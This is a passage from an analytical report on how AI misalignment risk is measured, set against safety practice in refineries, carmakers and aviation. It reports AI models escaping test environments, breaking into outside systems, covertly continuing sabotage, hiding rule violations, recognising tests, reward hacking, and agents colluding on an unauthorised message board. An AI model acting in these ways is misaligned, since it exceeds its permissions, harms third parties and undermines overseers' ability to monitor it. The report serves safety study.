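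Anthropic gave three reasons why the risk had grown anyway. A more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, especially one this skilled at computer security. It often works in ways that users find hard to follow, so they are less likely to notice a problem. People also give a reliable model wider permissions and check on it less. Anthropic itself had used Mythos Preview more broadly than earlier models, often with more access and less human involvement.

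The company compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide. Such a guide may be more careful than a novice, but clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs in more remote places, and the extra danger can outweigh the extra care.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, called the comparison faulty. A climber chooses the guide and the mountain, they argued, whereas most people are more like passengers on an aircraft in which AI is the engine. This is a fair point about who agreed to the risk, which resembles an externality in economics because it falls on people who didn't choose it. But it doesn't affect the multiplication, since an airline with a better engine can also put its passengers in more danger if it flies more of them over worse terrain.

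### What monitoring found

The worst incidents involved earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user asked the model to break out of a secured computer and notify a researcher. It did so, then published details of the exploit on public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's despite warnings to be careful. On rare occasions, it broke a rule and tried to hide it.

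Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with the earlier versions. After investigating, it was fairly confident that the models were trying to finish their tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goals.

Automated monitoring of the model's work, during training and in use by Anthropic's staff, gave very low rates for this kind of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Counted per | Rate |
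|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction | Completion in internal use | Under 0.01% |
| Starting a helper agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Completion in internal use | Under 0.01% |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour (earlier versions only) | Completion in internal use | Under 0.0002% |
| Putting confidential material on web pages that outsiders could open | Completion in internal use | Under 0.0002% |
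| Getting past network restrictions to shortcut a task | Training episode | About 0.01% |

A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If a task took 200 completions and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to get around a restriction, the chance of at least one attempt during the task would be about 2%. Anthropic gave only an upper limit, so the true rate may be well below 1 in 10,000, but it would be a serious mistake to read 0.01% as the risk per task.

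Anthropic believed that reckless tool use had become less frequent in the final version of the model, although the number of incidents had risen. It attributed the increase partly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour in the earlier versions.

The developer advised its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. This would make failures less severe, which a developer can do even when it does not know how to make them rarer.

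### A day of tests before internal use

Anthropic's staff could previously use a new model as soon as it passed the checks made during training. For Mythos Preview, the company first set aside 24 hours for alignment tests. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) ran about a dozen kinds of test. These included replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and pressing the model to steal a copy of itself, which it refused to do.

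The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff got access on 24 February. Monitoring of their use revealed the most worrying behaviour only after that, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them.

It gave several reasons why the tests had missed the problem. Automated testers struggle to imitate very long sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were too rare for the team to see without far more transcripts. Limiting access to a small group also limited the variety of work the model did. The testers had only a day, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

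This partly resembles Texas City, where improving injury rates persuaded executives not to intervene. Good results led Anthropic to widen the model's access and involve people less. But the company kept monitoring the model, which is how it found the incidents. The team behind the 24-hour test were also safety and security specialists, so this was not simply a case of a product department missing something that safety staff would have caught.

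A test's starting point can also affect its result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos Preview ordinary research tasks and saw no sabotage, so a score based only on those tasks would have been perfect. But when the testers started the model partway through an act of sabotage, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Verma and Tkeshelashvili emphasised that it usually did so covertly.

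### When a model recognises a test

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. People behave better when they know an inspector is watching, and a model may have learned to do something similar.

Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's internal activity, as well as its written reasoning, for signs that the model was considering whether it was being tested. It found evidence that the model was privately doing so in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Anthropic had not used this method on earlier models, so the figure can't show whether the behaviour has become more common. The model's written remarks about being tested were about 30% more common than those of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic thought this mostly reflected more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

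How misleading could this be? Let w be the share of tests that the model recognises, and f its failure rate when it does not recognise a test. If it always behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises, the measured failure rate is

(1 − w)f

With w at 29%, the measured rate is 0.71f, so the true rate is about 1.4 times the measured one. That error is small compared with others in this kind of work. It could be smaller still, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may behave the same either way. Anthropic judged the 29% low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model's behaviour.

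The average may hide a bigger problem, though. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that recognition was most common in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with a lot of autonomy, or coming across unethical information. If a model recognised 95% of the tests for the most dangerous behaviour, its true failure rate for that behaviour could be twenty times the measured rate. Anthropic can partly check for this by suppressing the internal signs of recognition and rerunning the tests, which it did as part of the 24-hour review.

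Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The following month, Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It ranks the model among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

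### How cheating can spread

A model can also cheat by finding a way to score well in training without doing what the task's designers wanted. AI researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding model might make a program pass its tests without making it work.

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic found that teaching models to cheat on coding tasks could lead to other kinds of misconduct. Ordinary safety training then reduced this misconduct more in chats than when the models acted as agents.

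A single overall score can mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of chats and 10% of agent tasks, and safety training cuts the rate to 1% in chats but only to 8% in agent tasks. If 90% of the safety tests are chats, the overall failure rate falls from 10% to 1.7%, which looks like a success. A customer who used the model for 80% agent tasks and 20% chats would see a failure rate of 6.6%.

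The study is evidence that misconduct can spread in this way, but not that it has done so in Anthropic's released models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains that the company deliberately set out to produce misaligned models for the study. It did not find that small changes to its normal training readily made a model misaligned in a coherent or subtle way. But the study used Claude Sonnet 4 models, and Anthropic warned that its confidence in applying the findings to Mythos Preview was significantly limited because Mythos Preview is much more capable.

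Normal training also contained some of the same opportunities to cheat. Anthropic checks its training tasks for such flaws and fixed many before training Mythos Preview, but it missed others. It later found that around half of its training environments for computer use either rewarded cheating or left openings for it. Older models had been unable to find those openings, and the company had not checked again with newer ones. A training task that is safe for one model can therefore be unsafe for the next, even if the task hasn't changed.

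### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

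A test that gives one agent one task could not have revealed what these agents would do together. Unlike these agents, the two backup agents that left a company without backups followed their instructions exactly, but both cases depended on agents affecting each other. Anthropic lists scenarios with several agents among the blind spots of its automated audit.

The number of agents also matters. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of starting something harmful, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one would do so. If that agent could then recruit others, a score of 99.9% for each agent would offer little reassurance.

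Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, all built by the same outside partner. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that customers get, as is standard in such evaluations.

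A model may mistake real use for a test, as well as a test for real use. If it acts with less restraint when it believes it is in a simulation, test recognition could make its real behaviour worse as well as making its test results look better.

The rate of these incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth elsewhere, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. This second rate looks about 2,500 times better, although neither the models nor the incidents had changed. The first rate is more useful for deciding whether to run another such evaluation,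 because it leaves out transcripts in which an incident was impossible.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the company's incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards. The company was also responding to a separate incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a UK AI Security Institute test. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain every incident.

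### From "very low" to "low"

In April, Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk from Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for its previous models. It also found errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models. In June, it still rated the risk from Mythos 5 as very low. The summary of that model's system card initially called the risk "low", and Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June.

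By August the estimate had changed to "low." The company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic did not plan to release a more powerful model it had developed internally, but was not slowing development broadly.

The September system card kept the new rating. It reports that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in the automated audit, though slightly worse than another model, Claude Opus 5. Yet Mythos 5.1 received a worse risk rating than Mythos 5 had in June. Anyone who followed only the audit scores would have expected the rating to stay the same or improve.

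But this does not prove that Mythos 5.1 was more dangerous than Mythos 5. Anthropic said it raised the estimate because the incidents had made it less certain. The earlier rating may have been too optimistic, and the danger may not have grown between June and September.

The ratings are also words rather than probabilities, so they are hard to use in the multiplication. A move from "very low" to "low" could mean the risk is two times or a hundred times as high.

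The rating did not change again with the next release. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 "remains 'low.'" But he thought Anthropic's assessments in this area came down to gathering a lot of data and then making an intuitive judgement.

### Did the companies' own checks work?

Most of this information comes from Anthropic. The company monitored its staff's use of Mythos Preview, reported that its 24-hour test had missed the worst behaviour, and called the model its riskiest in the same document as its best scores. A defender of current practice could reasonably say that the scores misled nobody. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz gave the company credit for revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

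The reply is a strong defence of monitoring but a weaker defence of scores. Anthropic learned of the worst Mythos Preview incidents by watching the model in real work, after the formal tests had gone well. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that testing before release remains necessary but cannot be the main means of control. A customer choosing a model from a table like Microsoft's would see the test results but not the incidents.

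Monitoring can also be slow. The fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company's first search missed the relevant transcripts, and staff came across them while gathering material to share with METR for an outside review.

Outside reviewers have not always had enough access to provide a strong check. METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

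An earlier review shows why access to non-public material matters. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. Anthropic shared such material with METR for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

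## Does work on quality also make systems safer?

Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behaviour by monitoring the model in use, which is a standard part of quality management. Defenders of the quality approach also argue that it builds safety into a product instead of adding it later, gives responsibility to the people who can change the design, removes the common faults that start many accidents, and gets customers to pay for the work.

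### Building safety in

In 1950 the American statistician W. Edwards Deming told Japanese executives that hiring more inspectors would not solve their quality problems. He later made this the third of his fourteen points for managers: "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a 2026 post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, applies the point to AI.

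Deming's reasoning is easy to put into symbols. If a share d of a factory's products are faulty and inspectors catch a share c of the faults, the share that reaches customers is

d(1 − c)

If 1 product in 100 is faulty and inspectors catch 95% of the faults, customers get a faulty product once in 2,000 purchases. The factory can lower that rate by improving either the process or the inspection. But if inspectors don't know what to look for, they catch none of the faults, and only a better process helps.

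So Deming's argument is stronger for emergent failures than for ordinary ones. When two agents together left a company without backups, inspecting each one separately would have revealed no fault. The designer could probably have prevented this by putting one agent in charge of the whole backup policy.

The Futurium post classes red teaming, test suites and output filters as inspection, and argues that they act too late. It promotes an alternative, a system meant to correct a model's internal state before a bad output forms, but gives no test results for it. A reader, Remy Wehrung, replied that mature industries combine safe design with monitoring and later oversight. That seems right, because prevention requires knowing what causes a fault. Repairing a training task that rewards cheating is prevention in Deming's sense, but Anthropic has to find the task before it can repair it.

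Some inspections also work better than the slogan implies. A study by Michael Toffel and colleagues looked at workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had inspected at random. Over the next four years, these workplaces had 9.4% fewer injury claims and 26% lower compensation costs, according to Capital & Main, a Californian news site, and the researchers detected no harm to profits. Random selection makes this much stronger evidence than most research on safety management. But a regulator's inspector examines machines and working practices and can demand changes, so this is more like improving a process than sorting finished goods.

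### Who can change the design

A safety specialist who finds a hazard usually needs someone else to remove it. NASA's safety staff had little power over the shuttle programme, and OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance worked outside the release process. A product team has engineers, a budget and the authority to change the design, so it can act on what it learns.

Research on factories gives this argument some support. *Toward a theory of the linkages between safety and quality* (Das, Pagell and colleagues, 2008) brought together two subjects that researchers had mostly studied separately. Two of the team, Behm and Veltri, had earlier applied the cost-of-quality categories to injuries. A later study, *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements*, used a survey of 198 manufacturers and their safety records to test whether safety and production support each other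 when managers plan and measure them together, and conflict when a firm runs them as "separate and unequal silos". The results broadly fit this idea, although the link between safety and operating results was indirect.

A weak, separate safety department may do badly because it is weak or because it is separate. The word "unequal" doesn't distinguish between these causes, which need different remedies. The Columbia board blamed weakness and recommended an independent authority.

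A team that controls a budget can also cut it. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found that managers under pressure to meet earnings forecasts may put workers at risk (EHS Today, *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?*). They traced the extra injuries to heavier workloads and lower spending. An AI company that sells shares to the public will also have earnings forecasts to meet.

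### Do certified firms have fewer injuries?

If quality work removes the causes of accidents, firms that adopt a quality management system should become safer. Several studies have tested this by looking at certification to ISO 9001 or the wider ISO 9000 family. Certification requires documented procedures, regular outside audits and a system for correcting mistakes.

The most favourable result comes from trucking. Naveh, Marcus and Allen (2003), in *ISO 9000's Effects on Accident Reduction in the U.S. Motor Carrier Industry*, matched each of 40 certified American carriers with 20 uncertified ones of similar size and cargo. Before certification, the certified carriers' safety records did not differ significantly from those of their closest matches. In the two years afterwards, the certified carriers had fewer crashes, and the difference was clearest for crashes in which a truck needed towing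 but nobody was hurt. Profitability predicted fatal and injury crashes better than certification did. Fatal crashes are rare, however, so an effect on them would be harder to detect in 40 firms.

Certification may also have been a sign of improvement rather than its cause. Naveh and colleagues visited a chemical haulier that was seeking certification after many accidents, one very severe. Its insurer was threatening to raise its rates, and it had already begun training drivers and reviewing every accident. The researchers acknowledge that any serious effort to improve might have worked as well. They also worry that trucking companies forced to get certified would comply only in name, which is a reason for caution about the quality systems that the EU's AI Act will require.

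Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, found that injury rates fell slightly at California employers that adopted ISO 9001, but total injury costs did not. If there were fewer injuries at the same total cost, the average injury cost more. We would expect this if quality work mostly prevented minor injuries, but the change in the injury rate was small, so the result could also be due to chance.

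Across countries, the effect is smaller still. Lim and Prakash (2017), in *From Quality Control to Labor Protection*, used data from 92 countries between 1993 and 2012 and found that a 1% increase in ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower workplace injury rate. At that rate, a country that doubled its certificates could expect about 2.7% fewer injuries. The link was stronger where laws protected workers weakly, so certification may partly make up for missing regulation. But national averages cannot show whether the certified workplaces themselves became safer.

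Poor work and accidents seem to occur together on building sites. ENR's *Study confirms link between quality work and safety* describes a study of a large Australian contractor over 31 months, which found a significant association between safety incidents and work that did not meet requirements. Rushed schedules could cause both, in which case a manager might reduce both by relaxing the schedule.

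Together, these studies make it likely that quality management modestly reduces ordinary accidents. They mostly count the same kind of harm as BP's injury rate did, so they support the quality approach for an AI product's everyday faults but provide almost no evidence about its worst ones.

### What carmakers learn from recalls

Quality engineers also learn from products that fail after they are sold. In root-cause analysis, they look for what caused a part to break, so that one fix can prevent faults in other products too.

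In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) tested whether carmakers do this. From 1995 to 2011, they followed 27 makes that accounted for about 95% of American passenger car sales. When a make recalled more cars in one year, its new cars had fewer defects the next year, and it had fewer recalls and fewer injuries from vehicle faults the year after that. The defect count covered all of the make's new models, including those it had not recalled, which suggests that engineers applied the lesson widely.

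The effect on injuries was small. The estimate, taken at face value, is that an increase in recalls equal to a full year's sales was associated with about 0.9 fewer injuries per million cars sold, compared with an average of about 70. This kind of learning also begins only after a failure, so it cannot prevent a first catastrophe.

### Reliability engineering for AI

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, September 2026) is the most thorough attempt to apply established methods to AI. It concludes that engineers can start with familiar tools if they redefine some of the terms.

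One such tool is failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and record the causes, warning signs and controls for each. For AI agents, the list has to include stale memory, excessive permissions and facts lost when one agent passes work to another. Engineers can also use accelerated testing, exposing a product to harsher conditions than normal so that it fails sooner. For an agent, these might be corrupted memory, faulty tools or web pages containing hidden instructions. After a failure, retraining the model or tightening its permissions counts as a repair, and staff compare the failure rate before and after. Any written argument that the system is reliable expires when the model, its documents or its tools change.

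The paper shows why failure rates need a record of use. It reanalyses 479 disengagements, occasions when a car left self-driving mode, from tests on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. For each company, the expected number in month t is

exp(α + βt) × x

where x is the number of miles driven that month, α sets the starting rate and e^β is the monthly change in disengagements per mile. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had only 58, but its rate was 0.593, about seven times as high. A ranking by raw counts would have put Waymo last.

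The disengagement rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. Waymo's appeared to fall by 2% a month, but its monthly figures were about twice as variable as expected under the simple model. Once the researchers allowed for that, they could not distinguish the fall from no change. They also warn that disengagement counts leave out dangerous driving in which nobody takes over, and should not be combined with crashes.

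No comparable records exist for AI agents. Pan and colleagues think the field lacks data more than it lacks theory. Registries of AI incidents record what went wrong but not how many tasks the agents performed, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from them. Most of the recent experiments use simulated tasks or faults that researchers introduced. The paper therefore recommends its controls as sound practice, without estimating how much they improve reliability in real use.

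The paper defines reliability unusually broadly. An agent's intended function includes respecting permissions and human oversight, and stopping to ask for help can count as success. In one example, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part seems to have failed, but Leveson would call this a safety problem. A reliability programme this broad could find accidents caused by interactions between parts, so its name matters less than whether its engineers study the whole system.

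### What customers can see

Such a programme costs money, and the market argument is that customers will pay for it. Amodei's remark that businesses value trust and reliability is plausible for faults they can observe. They quickly notice refusals, wrong answers and leaks, and can change supplier.

Customers are less likely to notice a reduction in rare catastrophes than in common failures. Suppose a business sends a model 10,000 requests a month, and the model wrongly refuses 1 in 200, makes a serious mistake in 1 in 1,000 and contributes to a catastrophe in 1 in a million. Over a year the business will see about 600 refusals and 120 serious mistakes, and it has only an 11% chance of seeing a catastrophe. A rival model that caused catastrophes one-tenth as often would reduce that chance to about 1%, but most customers would never notice the improvement. If the rival achieved it by refusing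 twice as many harmless requests, the business would see about 600 more refusals a year, and the safer model would lose some customers. The problem is worse when a catastrophe also harms people who bought nothing.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. In a study of 656 trucking firms by Corsi and colleagues (2002), cited by the National Academies, the 553 with satisfactory safety ratings made average annual profits of 3%, while the other 103 lost 4%. Safety may well pay in trucking, because crashes are expensive and visible and insurers charge for them. Profitable firms may also be able to afford better trucks and drivers.

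A much larger study, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell and colleagues, 2020), suggests the opposite. It examined more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those providing a safe workplace were generally less likely to survive. The researchers concluded that the market alone does not produce workplace safety. According to Oregon State University, organisations with injury claims survived up to 56% longer than those without, and the effect was strongest among larger, older companies. But costly claims tended to hurt young, small or fast-growing firms.

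A simple comparison of this kind can exaggerate the benefit of being unsafe, because a firm that lasts twenty years has more time to record an injury than one that closes after two. But even if the true effect were zero, that would count against the idea that competition rewards safe firms.

Safety can bring an AI company other commercial benefits. Stratechery's 2026 essay *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's mission attracts researchers and that its safety decisions tend to suit its business. When the company released Claude Fable 5, for example, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, saying this was needed to stop people getting round its safeguards. It also limited the model's help with building rival AI models, and first planned to hide that limit from users before deciding to disclose it. The essay accepts that Anthropic's safety reasons are sincere. But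 a company's choices when safety and profit align are poor evidence of what it will do when they conflict.

Airlines, by contrast, rarely advertise their safety. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) cites the historian Richard Popp's finding that airline advertisements in the 1930s already avoided mountains, night flights and maintenance work. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, when it responded to hijacking and bomb threats by reassuring passengers about its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert quoted by Gioino says this convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

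Gioino thinks Anthropic should stay quiet about safety, as airlines do, because talking about it makes the public think of danger. This advice is about a company's image and doesn't show that silence makes anyone safer. Airlines can stay quiet partly because regulators hold all of them to demanding standards, so passengers don't have to compare crash risks when they choose a flight. People who buy AI have no equivalent protection. If developers stopped competing on safety without a regulator to set a minimum standard, buyers would know less and developers would have one less reason to spend money on safety.

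### Harm before any sale

Customers have no influence over harm that happens before a product reaches them. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, made this objection to proposals in which a developer builds a system, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa argued that a sufficiently capable system could escape its test environment and do harm during development. He also argued that tests of a finished system do not reliably predict its behaviour after release. He accepted that rules like those for product safety might still be a useful part of a broader policy.

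In 2023 he had to rely mostly on small experiments. In one, a researcher tested mutated digital organisms in a separate environment to eliminate any whose mutations made them reproduce faster. The organisms escaped elimination by evolving to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. In another, people trained a simulated robot by rewarding it when it seemed to grasp an object. It learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera.

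By late 2026 both objections had better support. Anthropic had found signs that Mythos Preview often considered whether it was being tested. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and Pan and colleagues also cite reports from Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute of agents reaching real systems during tests. In these cases the harm to outsiders came from testing rather than from a customer's use of a product, so a check at the point of sale would have come too late.

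The incidents were far less serious than the catastrophe Korzekwa feared, and some began with ordinary mistakes, such as evaluators wrongly connecting a test environment to the internet. Pan and colleagues recommend blocking network access by default, listing the targets an agent may attack, and having a way to shut it down. Good quality control of the test environment could have prevented some of this harm. Korzekwa's argument is a strong objection to relying on inspection before release, an objection Deming shared, but it is much weaker against a quality programme that covers development from the start.

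### What quality work reduces, leaves alone and may worsen

Quality work is best at reducing failures that recur and break a written rule. Examples include Boeing's missing door plug bolts, an assistant's invented refund policies, and a test environment with an open internet connection. In car factories, managers know some of the causes of such failures. Shah, Ball and Netessine found in *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* that recalls for manufacturing faults rose with the number of options and models a plant handled and with how close it ran to full capacity. Consistent overtime was associated with an increase of more than 300% in such recalls, one of the researchers told Manufacturing Business Technology in *Less overtime worked translates to fewer recalls*.

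Quality work does much less about products that meet a bad specification, such as the 737 MAX software. Even after somebody finds such a flaw, companies react slowly. Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, found that carmakers took longer to recall cars for design flaws than for manufacturing flaws, and longer when the first report came from outside the company. Firms with more experience of recalls were quicker, so they do learn. But quality work does little to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened and breaks no existing requirement, because there is no complaint to investigate and no rule to enforce.

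Some quality improvements may make serious failures more likely. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents delegated work down a hierarchy. In some of them, adding levels of delegation led the agents to exceed their authority more often, even when they completed more tasks. A company that judged the system by completed tasks would then have chosen the more dangerous hierarchy.

A good reputation may also make a company less attentive. In the study of car recalls, Kalaignanam and colleagues found that makes that consumers rated higher for quality improved their reliability less after a large recall. One explanation they considered is that people dismiss a good brand's failure as an exception, which reduces the pressure to learn from it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the better brands may have had fewer defects left to remove. The danger would be greatest for an AI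 company whose customers were satisfied and whose first serious failure looked like bad luck.

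## What keeps rare and severe failures visible?

Refineries, airlines and navies still measure quality, but they have added other methods for dangers that seldom appear in quality figures. They adopted most of these methods after a disaster. AI companies have begun to copy several of them, in many cases only since the incidents of summer 2026.

### Counting major hazards separately

After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked the American Petroleum Institute (API) and the United Steelworkers union to develop national indicators for process safety. The API published its standard, Recommended Practice 754, on 22 April 2010. *API Presentation to U.S. CSB Panel Discussion* (2012) describes the standard's four tiers. The last column of the table below is only an illustration of what an AI company might record.

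| Tier | What a refinery records | Example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with the most serious consequences | A leak catches fire and does $100,000 of damage | An agent breaks into another organisation's live systems |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | 50 kg of flammable gas escapes outdoors within an hour | An agent leaves its test environment but reaches only its developer's own computers |
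| 3 | A challenge to a safeguard that stops short of Tier 2 | Pressure in a vessel exceeds its safe limit | A monitor blocks an agent that tries a stolen password |
| 4 | How well staff maintain the safeguards | An inspection of a critical alarm is overdue | A repair to a training task that rewards cheating is overdue |

The American Petroleum Institute's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) sets lower thresholds for more dangerous substances. An outdoor leak reaches Tier 1 at 500 kg for flammable gas but at 5 kg for the most poisonous gases. The guide excludes slips, trips and falls unless they are directly connected with a release, so a refinery cannot improve this record by preventing ordinary falls.

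Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators, which count what has already gone wrong. Their definitions are the same everywhere, so the public can compare results. Tiers 3 and 4 are leading indicators, which measure the state of safeguards before an accident. Each company chooses its own because plants differ. The API cites the safety researcher Andrew Hopkins, who thought it mattered little whether an indicator was called leading or lagging, as long as it measured whether the controls worked.

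In 2011, 75 American refineries reported 165 Tier 1 events, according to the American Petroleum Institute (API). That is 0.123 for every 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 people work in a year. In 2024, 94 refineries reported 90 events, and the rate was 47% lower, at 0.065. But more than four-fifths of that fall came between 2011 and 2012, when the API was still clarifying how to classify events. From 2012 to 2024 the rate fell by only 13%. There is no comparison group to show what would have happened without the standard.

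Even Tier 1 events are too rare to reveal much about a single plant. AFPM, an association of American fuel and petrochemical manufacturers, warns that changes from one year to the next are not statistically significant. The average refinery has about one Tier 1 event a year, so if events are independent, it will have none in almost 40% of years. A refinery with twice that rate would still have none in about one year out of seven.

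The lower tiers exist because, according to AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators*, a rise in mild events may warn of a severe one. This idea was doubtful when safety managers applied it to all workplace injuries, but it is more plausible here because events in the upper three tiers mostly involve the same danger, the escape of material or energy from the plant.

These counts can still become misleading. Managers can reduce the number of overdue inspections by moving the deadlines, and a fall in Tier 3 events may mean only that people have stopped reporting them. The API requires each site to share its figures for all four tiers with its employees every year. This is a useful check because an operator who knows an alarm is broken can see whether the figures include it.

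AI developers have no shared tiers for failures. Anthropic published rates for several kinds of misconduct by Mythos Preview, but each company chooses its own categories and units, so outsiders cannot compare rates across companies. A tier system for AI would need common definitions and a common measure of use, like the hours worked that refineries use.

### Starting from what must not happen

People can't count failures of a kind that no one has thought of. Analysts can look for such failures with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method based on Leveson's accident model. They start with the losses and work back to the commands that could cause them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which can be illustrated using a coding agent as an example.

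Suppose a company gives an agent access to its servers and asks it to keep enough disk space free. The analyst begins with a loss the company cannot accept, such as the permanent destruction of customer records. Having no working backup is a hazard, because a disk failure would then destroy the records. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the company must always have a working backup.

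Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. An engineer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the servers, and information comes back through logs and the agent's own reports. A second agent, which moves databases, can pause new backups. The diagram shows that neither agent learns what the other has done.

The analyst then checks each command against Leveson's four ways control can become unsafe. For the command to delete a backup, the results might look like this.

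| How the command could be unsafe | What could happen |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The disk fills up, and new backups fail |
| It causes the hazard itself | The agent deletes the only backup that works |
| It comes at the wrong time | The agent deletes the old backup before anyone has tested the new one |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent keeps deleting after it has freed enough space |

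In the last stage, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. The agent could delete the only working backup on the false assumption that the servers are still making new ones, when the second agent has paused those backups. This is how the company in the earlier example ended up with no backups. A more specific constraint is needed, under which the storage system must refuse to delete a backup until a newer one has passed a test. The storage system should enforce this because a written instruction would depend on the agent's understanding of the situation.

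This analysis finds the problem before it happens, without assuming that anything breaks. It does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so the company still has to decide which to address first.

The evidence that STPA works is promising but limited. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a good result for a modest effort, but the estimate was made in hindsight, and the study concerned the service's reliability rather than danger to people. Ladkin's objection also applies, since a careful analyst might have found the same defects by another method.

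An STPA diagram goes out of date as soon as somebody gives the agent a new tool or password, so a company that does the analysis only once, before launch, will have a diagram that no longer describes the system in use.

In 2025, Mylius reviewed the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI and found references to workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Outside researchers have demonstrated such methods. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), for example, works through the case of an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages.

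### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Unlike a success rate, it gives reviewers specific assumptions to challenge. For the coding agent, the main claim might be that it can safely manage this company's disk space. One supporting claim would be that it cannot delete the last working backup, and the evidence might be that the storage system blocked all 3,000 attempts to do so in a test. That evidence assumes the block stays on, so a reviewer could ask who can switch it off and whether the agent can.

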